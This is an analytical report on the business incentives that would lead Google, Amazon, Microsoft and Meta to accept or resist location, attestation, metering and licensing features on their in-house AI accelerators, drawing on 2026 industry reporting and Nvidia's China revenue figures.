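# Governance incentives of cloud companies that design their own AI chips

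## The companies, their chips and what verification would ask of them

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta run some of the largest data centers in the world, for their own services, for customers who rent computing power over the internet, or both. The industry calls such companies hyperscalers. All four buy AI chips from Nvidia and also design their own: Google's TPU (Tensor Processing Unit), Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator).

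Researchers and lawmakers have proposed that AI chips include functions that let an outside party check where a chip is or what it is doing. Nvidia, which sells its chips to others, is the obvious company to ask. A cloud company that designs its own chips, installs them in its own data centers and often runs its own software on them may have different reasons to accept or resist such checks.

### Accelerators, bought and in-house

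An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models much faster than a general-purpose processor can. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), and a general-purpose processor loses time fetching numbers from memory and writing results back. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* explains that a TPU reads the data once and passes it through thousands of small arithmetic units, which add up the results along the way. Accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's internal numbers and can take months on thousands of linked chips. Inference is using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

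Merchant vendors, such as Nvidia and AMD, make their living by selling accelerators to other companies. An in-house accelerator is one that a hyperscaler designs first of all for its own data centers. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70%, and gave a projection that servers with custom chips would make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. (An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip designed for one kind of task.)

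Calling these chips "in-house" overstates things a little. Two American companies, Broadcom and Marvell, share about 95% of the business of co-designing them, by the same account, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them for all four hyperscalers. All four also still buy from Nvidia. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*, reporting from the December 2026 conference of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm, says AWS plans to install another two million Nvidia processors over two years. ITPro's *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative* reports that Microsoft still works with Nvidia and AMD for training large language models. A verification scheme that covered only the in-house chips would therefore leave much of these companies' computing unchecked.

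An in-house chip reduces the number of parties who have to agree. With a merchant chip, Nvidia would have to build in the verification function and a cloud company would have to accept it. With an in-house chip, one company decides about the chip, the firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs it), the server and the building. That company would also pay for the function, hold the evidence and often be the party under examination.

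Google has the oldest of the four programs. Its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, is open to any cloud customer. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) presented two successors in April, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for serving models to users. In November, Google added the TPU 8tx, which uses the 8t's silicon for work on confidential data, and the TPU 8i Max, which puts two 8i chips in one package (Tom's Hardware, *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*). Google still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon" that month.

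Amazon made Trainium3 generally available in December 2025. A year later it announced Trainium3SR, a companion chip that generates a model's answer after a standard Trainium3 has processed the question. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* reports that the new chip is available to customers in a limited preview, while *亞馬遜自研AI晶片效能佳 台鏈沾光*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網, dates its launch to the first half of 2027. Both date Trainium4 to the second half of 2027.

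Microsoft started later and has focused on inference. Its Maia 200 chip is in production and runs OpenAI models, Microsoft's own models and part of Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Its successor, Maia 300 (described in ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Announces Next-Generation Custom AI Chip Maia 300 For AI Inference*, 2026), should follow in 2027. Nvidia hardware still handles most Copilot-related work, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip*.

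Meta first used its chips to rank posts and recommend content. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), published in March, reported that MTIA 300 was in production for training these ranking models, MTIA 400 had completed laboratory tests, and MTIA 450 and 500 were planned for 2027 for generative AI. Later reports are less detailed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September*, relayed a July Reuters report that an MTIA chip would enter production in September. In mid-September, The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) reported that MTIA 450, code-named Arke, was still in testing.

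| Family | Current generation, late 2026 | Main use | Design and manufacturing partners | Who can use it | According to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU (Google) | Ironwood (7th); four 8th-generation systems announced | Training and inference | Broadcom and MediaTek (for Ironwood); TSMC | Google and its cloud customers, among them Anthropic | Google Cloud; Tom's Hardware |
| Trainium (Amazon) | Trainium3; Trainium3SR announced; Trainium4 due in the second half of 2027 | Training and inference | Annapurna Labs (owned by Amazon), Marvell, Alchip; TSMC, ASE | Amazon and its cloud customers, among them Anthropic | Hardwareluxx; Tom's Hardware; 聯合新聞網 |
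| Maia (Microsoft) | Maia 200; Maia 300 due in 2027 | Inference | Marvell; TSMC | Microsoft, for its own services and the OpenAI models it serves; talks with Anthropic not final | ITPro; Tom's Hardware; The Free Press Journal |
| MTIA (Meta) | MTIA 300 in production; MTIA 400 nearing deployment in March 2026; 450 and 500 due in 2027 | Ranking and recommendation; generative inference from MTIA 400 on | Broadcom; TSMC | Meta, for its own services | Meta; Tom's Hardware |

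A report on how a chip is used may expose its user's secrets, so it matters who the user is. Secrets on MTIA chips are Meta's own, while those on a TPU or a Trainium chip may belong to a paying tenant, such as the AI developer Anthropic, which has committed to up to a million TPUs. Meta may acquire tenants too. *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company is building a cloud business, though it is unclear whether that business would offer MTIA chips.

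### Four kinds of verification feature

A verification feature is a function of a chip, its firmware or its server that gives an outside party, the verifier, evidence about the chip's location, state or use. The operator is whoever runs the data center. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of such functions, drawing on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Four of these functions matter most here.

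Location verification estimates where a chip is by timing messages sent over a network. Servers at known places each send the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a key that no other chip has, and each server measures how long the reply took. Each delay gives a rough distance, and the distances from several servers narrow the chip's location to a region. Network congestion and indirect routes make the estimate less precise.

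Attestation responds to a challenge with a signed statement about the chip's identity and the software it has loaded. On its own, it does not show where the chip is or how much work it has done.

Metering, which O'Gara and colleagues call "compute accounting", measures how much work chips have done. Meters on the chip count clock cycles or some other sign of activity and produce a signed total. A verifier could compare the total with a legal threshold, such as the 10^26 operations above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. Google gives a full Ironwood pod, a cluster of 9,216 linked chips, a peak speed of 42.5 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed the pod would need about 27 days to reach 10^26, and real training runs fall short of peak. A verifier would learn almost nothing from a single chip's total. It would need the totals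 from all 9,216, and some reason to believe that the operator had not left other chips out of the count. O'Gara and colleagues point to this kind of selective reporting, and to the possibility that a developer splits its work among several data centers or cloud companies.

The last kind is a licence that the chip needs in order to run. A regulator issues a cryptographic key that permits a set amount of computation, and when that runs out the owner must obtain another key or the chip stops. Location checks, attestation and metering produce evidence that somebody then has to act on, whereas a licence restricts the chip directly. It is therefore a much larger demand on a company whose search engine or cloud business depends on the chips. O'Gara and colleagues reserve licences for cases where the risks are high enough or the chip's owner is not trusted.

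According to the same paper, some of these functions could be added without new silicon, through firmware or driver updates that use security hardware already on the chip. This could be much faster. Meta says hardware often reaches production two years after its designers decide what it is for, so a function that needs a new circuit might miss a generation or two of chips. Meta has shortened its own cycle to about six months per chip by building from interchangeable parts. Google took another shortcut with its TPU 8tx, pairing an existing accelerator with a different host processor to make a system for confidential work.

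The other functions depend on attestation, because a meter reading or a location report is unreliable if someone has replaced the software that produces it. Attestation usually has five steps.

1. The chip holds a secret key inside its root of trust, a small, protected part of the system from which all other checks start. The key never leaves it. A matching public key goes to the verifier beforehand, with some assurance that it belongs to a genuine chip.
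2. When the chip starts up, the root of trust measures the software as it loads. The measurement is a hash, a short string of digits calculated from the whole program. Changing even one character of the program yields a different string.
3. The verifier sends a random number as its challenge.
4. The chip combines the measurement with the random number, signs the two together with its secret key and sends back the result.
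5. The verifier uses the public key to check the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it has just sent, and looks up the measurement in a list of approved values.

The random number stops an operator from recording a genuine reply and replaying it after changing the software. The list of approved values identifies programs that somebody has examined and found acceptable, since a signature proves only that this chip loaded this program. For an in-house accelerator, the company that wrote the firmware would naturally write the list, and an outsider may not want to rely on its judgment.

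A version of this check is coming to a commercial product, the TPU 8tx. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes how the host processor checks each accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it access to protected memory. But that check runs between two parts of one server, to protect customers' sensitive data. Before it could be extended to a government, someone would have to decide which government would use it and what that government would be trying to find out.

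### Two verifiers with different needs

An export authority, such as the US Commerce Department, restricts the sale of advanced chips to certain countries and wants to find the ones smuggled there. It needs to know which chip is responding and where it is, but has little need to know what the chip computes. It has legal power over the American companies involved, and it usually suspects a buyer or reseller further down the supply chain. O'Gara and colleagues present location verification partly as a convenience for honest owners, who could show cheaply that they still have the chips they bought. Smuggling is less of a concern for an accelerator that goes from the factory into its designer's own data center.

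If the United States and China agreed to limit certain kinds of AI development, China might want to check American compliance. Its inspectors would need to know whether the Maia chips that Microsoft runs in Des Moines, Iowa, were only serving Copilot users or were also being used for work the agreement forbids, and whether Microsoft had more of them elsewhere. A location check good enough for the Commerce Department would answer almost none of this, because the inspectors would already accept that the chips were in Des Moines. They would need metering, attestation and a complete count of chips. They would also have no legal authority over Microsoft, and the company and its government might be cheating together. The hardware would therefore have to withstand tampering by a state, and O'Gara and colleagues list protection at that level among the open problems.

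### Three premises about the hyperscalers

The argument that hyperscalers would accept verification more readily than Nvidia rests on three claims about their business.

One claim about these companies is that they rent out computing power and do not sell chips. If that holds, the company that designed the accelerator keeps it, and there is no buyer who could object to a tracking function or lose the chip to smugglers. The claim has weakened in 2026, since Google now sells TPU systems for other companies' data centers and Amazon has explored doing the same with Trainium.

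These companies already use attestation to protect their own servers, and they collect fleet telemetry, meaning measurements of identity, health, utilization and power from every machine they run. Meta, for example, describes monitoring tools for its hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips that reach from the software down to the hardware. It is therefore also common to assume that the companies already do most of the work verification would require, so a verifier would only need a copy of existing records and the engineering would cost little. That assumption leaves open whether the verifier could rely on the copy.

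The remaining premise is that hyperscalers have little at stake in China. A merchant vendor could lose orders if its Chinese customers came to suspect that its chips were reporting on them, a risk that a company selling almost nothing in China does not face. But having little at stake also removes a reason to adopt verification. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip companies might adopt it to reach customers whom export controls would otherwise put off limits, although they expect governments to demand very high confidence before rolling back any controls. A hyperscaler not seeking such customers would gain little access from adopting verification.

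## How renting or selling chips changes who pays for a verification feature

A company that designs its own chip pays for any verification feature on it, and it will do so willingly only if it gets back more than it spends. That condition fits into a simple inequality. The designer gains from the feature if

B_op + B_lic + B_cust > cN + L

The left side holds the gains. B_op, the operating benefit, is what the company saves because the feature exposes stolen chips, faulty chips and billing errors. B_lic is the value of the licences or contracts the company wins because its chips have the feature. B_cust is what customers pay for the protection it gives them. On the right side, c is the feature's cost per chip (including a share of the one-off design work), N is the number of chips that carry it, and L is the profit lost from buyers who distrust the feature and go elsewhere.

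Nobody outside these companies can estimate the terms of the inequality with any confidence, but it still shows which way each term moves when a company switches from renting out a chip to selling it.

### The terms for an owner and for a seller

Amazon could add a feature to its Trainium servers that produces a signed report of a chip's identity and location. If Amazon rents the servers out through AWS, it bears the loss when someone removes one from the building, so an early warning is worth money to it. If Amazon sells the server to a bank instead, the bank bears that loss and benefits from the warning. Amazon might save a little on false warranty claims, but it can recover the rest of the benefit only by charging the bank more. Selling therefore shifts most of B_op to the buyer.

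The more chips a designer sells, the more a verification feature must save on each chip it keeps. Let b be the operating benefit from each chip the designer keeps and c the feature's cost per chip, ignoring licences, customer payments and distrust. A designer that keeps all N chips gains if bN > cN, or b > c. If it sells a share s of them, the condition becomes (1 − s)bN > cN, or b > c/(1 − s). A company that sells half its chips therefore needs each remaining chip to save twice the feature's cost per chip, and one that sells 80% needs each to save five times that cost. A company that sells all its chips gets no operating benefit, so it has to recover the cost from licences or customers.

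Selling and renting also differ in when a chip earns money. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that a chip Amazon sells brings in revenue as soon as it leaves the warehouse, while a chip it rents out can earn more over five or six years (Ehsan, 2026, *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies*). A company that rents out its chips can collect small savings from a verification feature in each of those years, whereas a seller has to get paid for the feature on the day of the sale and may still have to fix its bugs for years afterwards.

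The export-licence benefit of a verification feature, B_lic, is the only term that may improve when a company sells its chips instead of renting them out. Exporters need a licence to ship chips to some countries. If a location check persuaded the authorities to grant one, the chip's designer would earn the whole profit on the sale. A company that rents out its chips can often serve a foreign customer from a data center in another country, so a licence may be worth less to it.

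There is some evidence for B_cust. ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) reports that Google says outside organizations have asked it for specialized encryption. The TPU 8tx, Google's system for confidential work, is partly a response. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* reports that Google is aiming it at government agencies and regulated industries, with availability in 2027. So some customers want specialized encryption enough for Google to build a product around it, but it is unclear how much extra they will pay.

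But these customers want to protect their own data. Attestation helps with that, and the signed statement it produces could also go to an outside verifier. A meter that reports a customer's total computation to a regulator gives the customer no protection, so it is hard to see why the customer would pay for it.

Selling chips instead of renting them also changes B_cust. A tenant wants proof about a machine because somebody else controls it. A bank that installs the machine in its own building controls it and so needs less proof. The exception is a buyer that is itself a cloud company, because its tenants would want the same assurance as Google's or Amazon's tenants.

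A company that sells its chips can try to pass the cost of a verification feature on to buyers, and on an expensive chip the increase may look trivial. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of $20,000 to $25,000 for a Trainium3 chip, against about $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia GB200. A feature that cost a hypothetical $10 per chip would add $10 million to the bill for a million chips, but less than 0.1% to the price of each.

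When a company sells its chips, the main added cost of a verification feature is lost customers. A company that uses its chips only for its own services has no chip customers to lose. One that rents them out can lose customers, but those customers have already accepted that someone else runs the machines, so one more measurement may not bother them much. Buyers may object more, because they often pay for a machine in order to control it.

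The investment bank TD Cowen estimates that Google makes an operating margin of 20% on TPU sales, against about 35% for its cloud business as a whole, according to ot.gr, a Greek news site relaying a CNBC report. At a 20% margin, each sale of a $25,000 chip would earn $5,000, though this is only an illustration because the margin and the price come from different companies. Losing one sale would then cost as much as adding the $10 feature to 500 chips, so if distrust drove away more than one sale in 500, L would exceed the entire cost of the feature's hardware.

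That assumes a chip earns nothing if a buyer refuses it, but in late 2026 it would probably earn quite a lot. Jassy said that advanced chipmakers share one manufacturer and "everybody gets an allocation", and Ehsan points out that every Trainium chip sold outside is one that AWS cannot rent to the customers in its $578 billion backlog. If a distrustful buyer refused a chip, Amazon could rent it out itself and, by Jassy's own account, make more from it in the long run. Nvidia also has more demand than it can satisfy and could sell to another buyer, but it has no comparable cloud business through which to rent the chip out. L is therefore low for any company with scarce chips, especially one that both rents and sells them, but it will rise if the shortage ends.

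### Google's move into selling

Google rented out TPUs for years before it said, with its first-quarter results in 2026, that it would sell them for use in customers' own data centers. The Information, which had reported the plan the previous autumn, quotes chief executive Sundar Pichai as promising them to a "select group of customers", particularly in financial services and frontier AI.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, booked its first revenue from these contracts in the second quarter. Hardwareluxx's *Aufbau zum NVIDIA-Konkurrenten*, citing Alphabet's latest quarterly report, states that the company had signed only a limited number of them and expected most of the revenue in 2027. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by the third quarter TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth. But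 Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said that the ordinary cloud platform still brought in the vast majority of its revenue that quarter.

Reuters adds that Alphabet does not publish separate revenue or margins for TPUs. Outsiders have to estimate, and their estimates differ a good deal. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* gives Morgan Stanley's figures, which assume that Google will sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027. (The industry measures large orders by the electrical power they draw.)

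| Forecaster | TPU sales, 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | According to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD Cowen | $9.4 billion in the second half | $62.5 billion | – | ot.gr |
| Morgan Stanley | – | $84 billion | $108 billion | IEEE ComSoc |
| Wells Fargo | about $9 billion in the third quarter alone | $99 billion | – | ot.gr |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | $12 billion | – | over $135 billion | The Straits Times |

These are analysts' forecasts, and they do not all count the same things. Bloomberg Intelligence includes related software and hardware but excludes customers who use TPUs through Google's cloud. Wells Fargo expected about as much revenue in three months as TD Cowen did in six. Even the lowest figure for 2027 would make Google a large chip seller. At TD Cowen's estimated margin of 20%, sales of $62.5 billion would yield $12.5 billion in operating profit, and losing 1% of those sales to distrust would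 reduce that profit by $125 million.

At a Goldman Sachs conference in September, Kurian described three ways Google makes money from TPUs. It rents them out in its own cloud, sells complete systems for customers' data centers, and sells through a cloud venture with the investment firm Blackstone. In late October, Oracle and Google jointly announced that Oracle's cloud would provide TPUs from 2027, making it the first large cloud platform outside Google to do so. The Blackstone venture is building a platform in the United States that might offer TPUs to customers before Oracle does, according to ServerNews' *Oracle станет первым гиперскейлером, предлагающим Google TPU* (2026).

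Anthropic is the biggest customer, with an October 2025 TPU agreement worth tens of billions of dollars. Kurian named it as one of the companies that buy systems for their own data centers. CNBC confirmed in October that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, according to ot.gr, but Reuters refers only to reported talks. Meta has signed a multi-year contract to rent TPUs and was also considering buying them for its own data centers, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*.

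All three compete with Google in AI models. The bank Mizuho describes the Anthropic deal as Google equipping its most direct competitor. This rivalry is a source of L that has nothing to do with foreign governments. Anthropic might accept a chip that reports its total computation to an auditor, but object strongly if Google could read the same report, because Google could then estimate the size of the model Anthropic was training. A verification feature that sent its evidence through the chip's designer would be hard to sell to such a customer.

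With so few contracts, L would also come in large amounts at a time. A merchant vendor with thousands of buyers might lose a few, but Google could lose several percent of its sales with a single buyer. One large buyer may therefore be able to insist that Google leave a feature out. These buyers already use their position to negotiate. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reportedly got 30% lower prices from Nvidia simply because TPUs were available as an alternative.

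### Amazon's plan for late 2027

Amazon has followed about a year and a half behind. Jassy wrote in his April 2026 annual letter to shareholders, according to Amazon's summary, that Amazon made money from its chips only by renting them through its cloud. If the chip business had sold that year's chips to AWS and outside customers, as other chip companies do, its annual revenue would have been about $50 billion. Jassy thought it "quite possible" that Amazon would one day sell racks of them.

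In June, Amazon was already in talks to sell its Trainium chips to outside data centers. Peter DeSantis, who runs its chip and AI model work, confirmed the talks at a Paris conference without naming the potential customers. He also mentioned growing demand outside the United States for computing power under local control, according to ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. Buyers who want local control are unlikely to want a feature that reports to an American company or agency, so some of the demand that draws Amazon into selling chips would also raise L.

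On October 29, Jassy said that external sales would start in late 2027. Ehsan notes that Amazon named no buyer, price, volume or chip generation, and that Jassy expects to review the balance between selling and renting "probably every year". The research firm SemiAnalysis takes the plan to concern Trainium3 (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*). Amazon's intention is firm, but the company has a good deal of room to scale the plan back.

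TechSpot reports that Amazon's engineers are testing its Trainium chips in data centers that AWS did not build and with networking equipment from different makers, and that the company will first ship ready-to-use systems. Gaurav Gupta of the research firm Gartner told Bloomberg that selling chips into another company's data center would be a huge challenge, according to iDNES.cz's *Amazon dodá své čipy do firemních datových center. Míří na zákazníky Nvidie*. A verification feature would add to the challenge, because Amazon would have to make it work on networks that it neither designed nor runs.

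Since December 2025, Amazon's chip designers, Annapurna Labs, have belonged to a unit that reports directly to Jassy and has its own profit and loss account outside AWS, according to Xie and colleagues. AWS runs the machines and would collect the operating benefit, while Annapurna would pay for the feature and, once it sells to outsiders, would lose the distrustful buyers. The inequality could therefore hold for Amazon as a whole but fail for the unit that decides what goes on the chip. Jassy could overrule that unit or have AWS pay it for the feature, but someone at Amazon would first have to make the case for doing so.

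### Microsoft and Meta

Jassy said in October that "effectively two" companies have both a large cloud and a chip strong enough to sell, according to Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026). He named neither, though Google and Amazon are the obvious pair. As Amazon's chief executive, he isn't a neutral judge of Microsoft's chips, but the public record also supports his claim.

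Microsoft is seeking outside customers for its Maia chips, and Anthropic has reportedly discussed renting them, according to IEEE ComSoc. Microsoft would still own and operate the rented chips and keep all of the operating benefit, but it would have a tenant who might object to verification. It is unclear whether Microsoft has placed any Maia servers at sites other than its own.

If Meta rented out its MTIA chips through the cloud business it is reportedly building, it would still own and run them. For now, Meta matters more as a potential customer. If it installs Google's TPUs in its own data centers, it will have the same reasons as any other buyer to distrust a verification feature that Google controls. A company that favors verification on the chips it designs can therefore still resist it on the chips it buys.

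### Why some smaller clouds declined TPUs

Google spent part of 2025 trying to place TPUs with smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, including CoreWeave and Crusoe, but most of those talks led to no deal. Within about a week of Google's first-quarter announcement, executives at three such companies (Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave) told The Information that they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon.

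Marc Boroditsky of Nebius said that 99% of the demand his company sees is for Nvidia chips, and that the few people who ask about TPUs are often former Google employees. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that the largest users of TPUs also buy huge numbers of Nvidia chips, so buying Nvidia chips to rent out looks like the safer investment. Chuck Fisher of Lambda said, "We bleed green at Lambda," referring to Nvidia's color. All three companies depend on Nvidia as their main supplier and a key investor, and some also have it as a major customer.

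None of these reasons concerns tracking or attestation, so the refusals are not evidence that buyers distrust verification. They do suggest that Google has a hard market to enter, which could still affect its willingness to add a verification feature. A newcomer trying to win customers from a familiar supplier does not want to give them another reason to stay, so Google and Amazon may be more cautious about an unpopular feature than their size would suggest. Most of that worry would disappear if Nvidia's chips had the same feature.

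Larger companies have been more willing to offer TPUs. Oracle will offer them alongside chips from several other makers, but it is also expanding its use of Nvidia systems to "multi-gigawatt scale" (Nellis, *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings*). An Oracle customer who disliked a TPU function could switch to an Nvidia machine in the same cloud.

### What the designer still controls after a sale

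A company that sells a chip can keep some control over it. Kurian describes a TPU system as hardware, system software, compilers (which translate programs into instructions a particular chip can carry out) and optical networking that Google assembles and sells together. A buyer who wanted to remove a verification feature would have to deal with several layers of Google's work.

Firmware is the most important of these. A designer can build a chip that stores the designer's public key and uses it at each start to check the firmware for the designer's digital signature. The chip refuses to run firmware without that signature. The owner cannot substitute firmware that leaves out the location check, because only the designer has the secret key needed to sign it. The designer could therefore keep a function in place for the life of the chip, or add one later through an update.

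A customer that owns its chips can avoid verification by refusing the firmware update or disconnecting the machines from the internet. A location check that depends on timed messages gets no reply from a disconnected machine. The designer would then have to rely on the contract, for example by offering repairs, spare parts and technical help only to customers that install current firmware.

Such a term would have some force, because buyers need the help. In 2025 Anthropic assigned dozens of developers to work with Amazon staff on getting more than a million Trainium chips running, according to iDNES.cz. One software company gave up on switching to Amazon's chips even with Amazon's help. This dependence may weaken as the tools improve. Google and Amazon have released open-source software that lets programs written in PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, run on their chips without being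 rewritten. But that software runs well above the firmware, and publishing it doesn't give anyone the key used to sign the lower layers.

In its own data centers, a cloud company collects measurements over a network that it runs. In a customer's building, the customer decides whether measurements leave, and a bank or a rival AI developer has good reason to block them. Kurian describes what the buyer receives, but not who updates the system afterwards or whether it sends Google any measurements. The Oracle agreement raises the same questions. Oracle will provide the power, cooling and data center networking, but it is unclear how far Google's staff will administer the TPUs.

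Leasing falls between renting and selling. The Information reports that Google has discussed financing for special companies that would buy TPUs and lease them to users, and had already agreed with an investment firm to fund a leasing venture. The owner of a leased chip wants to know that it still exists, where it is and whether it works. Part of a verification feature's operating benefit therefore goes to the lessor and its lenders, who could require a location check in the lease. Google has a similar interest in the TPUs that Fluidstack, a data center company, is helping to deliver to Anthropic, because Google has guaranteed billions of dollars in leases and debt for those deployments.

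Control of this kind also adds to L. The same signing key that prevents an owner from removing a location check would let the designer add a meter, or a licence function that stops the chip. A buyer has to trust that the designer will not do so, and that no government will force it to. The designer could ease this worry by promising in the contract not to add such functions without the owner's consent, but a verifier would then depend on the owner's consent too.

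### A company that both rents and sells

Google's position is the closest to Nvidia's. When Google sells a TPU, the buyer gets most of the operating benefit, Google can lose the sale if the buyer distrusts the feature, and Google has to recover the feature's cost through the price. A possible export licence is also worth more to Google than before. Amazon will face the same changes from late 2027 if it keeps to its plan. Little has changed for Microsoft and Meta.

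Google and Amazon will still keep very large numbers of chips for themselves and their tenants, though, and the old calculation still applies to those chips. They can also treat the chips they keep differently from the ones they sell. Since much of a verification feature may be firmware, Google could use one design for every TPU, turn the feature on in its own data centers and leave it off in the systems it sells. Google would then keep the operating benefit in its own data centers and avoid most of the lost sales.

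Leaving the feature switched off on sold systems would suit Google better than an export authority, which worries most about chips that are no longer in their designer's possession. The authority would have to require the feature on sold systems or use licences to give Google an incentive to enable it. A buyer who learned that the feature was present but switched off might also ask who could switch it on.

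## Revenue at risk in China and with other foreign customers

Foreign customers, especially those in China, have good reason to ask who could switch on a verification feature, because it may be a company that has to obey the US government. If they stop buying, the lost profit adds to L, the cost of distrust in the inequality above. The usual view is that this cost is high for Nvidia and low for the hyperscalers.

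### What Nvidia's China figure counts

Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $7.9 billion from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, for the quarter to July 26, about 8% of its $96.2 billion total. The annual figures in edgar.tools' *Segment Information* show that China's share of revenue used to be larger.

| Nvidia's fiscal period | Revenue from customers headquartered in China | Total revenue | China's share |
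|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 28, 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 26, 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 25, 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 26, 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

Chinese customers' share of Nvidia's revenue has fallen mostly because Nvidia sells so much more elsewhere. Its revenue from Chinese customers was slightly higher in the first half of the current fiscal year than in the whole of the year to January 2024.

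These figures group sales by the headquarters of the direct customer, the company that buys from Nvidia. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping destination may be somewhere else. If a Chinese internet company buys chips from Nvidia for a data center in Malaysia, the sale counts as Chinese. If the same company gets its chips through a Taiwanese server maker, the sale counts as Taiwanese. If it rents chips from a Malaysian data center company, it doesn't appear in the figures.

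A large part of the $7.9 billion probably has little to do with chips installed in China. Nvidia divides its revenue into data center products and "edge computing", which covers everything else. Edge computing brought in only $7.2 billion worldwide that quarter, so even if Chinese customers had bought all of it, they must also have bought almost $0.7 billion of data center products. Yet Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 includes no revenue from data center computing in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Sales of networking equipment, and sales to Chinese companies for their sites abroad, would help explain the difference.

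The headquarters figure may also understate what Nvidia could lose. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in November Nvidia told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator in Southeast Asia could therefore rent almost half its capacity to Chinese companies and still meet that requirement. If those tenants objected to a tracking function, the operator might buy fewer chips, and the loss would appear in Nvidia's accounts under a country other than China.

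In November, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 25. If sales to customers headquartered in China had stayed at $7.9 billion, their share of revenue would have fallen to just under 7%.

### What the H20 dispute cost

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within US limits on sales to China. In late July 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss alleged security risks in the H20 and American efforts to track chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia responded that its chips contain no "kill switches" or hidden backdoors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that a location check based on message delays requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. According to the same article, Nvidia nevertheless treats worries about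 tracking and backdoors as the same problem, a loss of trust among overseas customers.

TrendForce, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia's H20 chip brought in only about $50 million in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, even though the US government had granted export licences. That was less than 0.1% of the company's revenue for the quarter.

It's hard to say how much of this was due to suspicion. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, blamed geopolitical tensions and growing competition in China, and did not single out tracking. Washington's decisions also had a large effect. Nvidia's figures imply that revenue from customers headquartered in China fell from $9.7 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $4.0 billion in the next, after the Trump administration restricted H20 sales and before Beijing issued any summons.

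The dispute shows that suspicion can arise before a verification feature exists, since Beijing was reacting to an American debate about tracking. Nvidia may therefore have already lost some sales to distrust, and L should include only the further sales that a real feature would drive away. L could be small if Chinese buyers already assume that the chips report on them. It would be larger if Nvidia's denials had reassured some of them, because Nvidia could no longer make the same denials about a chip that did report its location.

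### The four hyperscalers in China

The hyperscalers' exposure takes several forms, and only some of them depend on what their chips do.

Hyperscalers have almost no revenue to lose from direct sales of their in-house accelerators in mainland China, the closest equivalent to Nvidia's business. Only Google already sells its accelerators, and its known customers are American. A chip as fast as Google's Ironwood would also need a US licence to enter China.

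Cloud regions, meaning groups of data centers that serve one area, are a second source of income. Two Chinese companies, Sinnet and NWCD, have long operated Amazon's regions in Beijing and Ningxia, and a third, 21Vianet, has done the same for Microsoft. Google has no cloud region on the mainland, and Meta has sold no cloud services there. The local partners hold the customer contracts and run the machines, so a verifier in Washington would have to go through a Chinese operator. But export rules make it unlikely that those regions contain current TPU, Trainium or Maia chips. If they contain none, a feature on those chips would not affect their customers.

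Other income from China can be much larger. Meta's social networks are blocked on the mainland, yet the company attributed about $18 billion of its 2024 revenue, or 11%, to China. Most of this came from Chinese retailers and game companies that advertise to people in other countries. As a share of revenue, Meta earned more from China that year than Nvidia does now. Amazon also depends on China, because many of the sellers on its marketplaces are based there. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee in 2024 that China accounted for only about 1.5% of his company's revenue.

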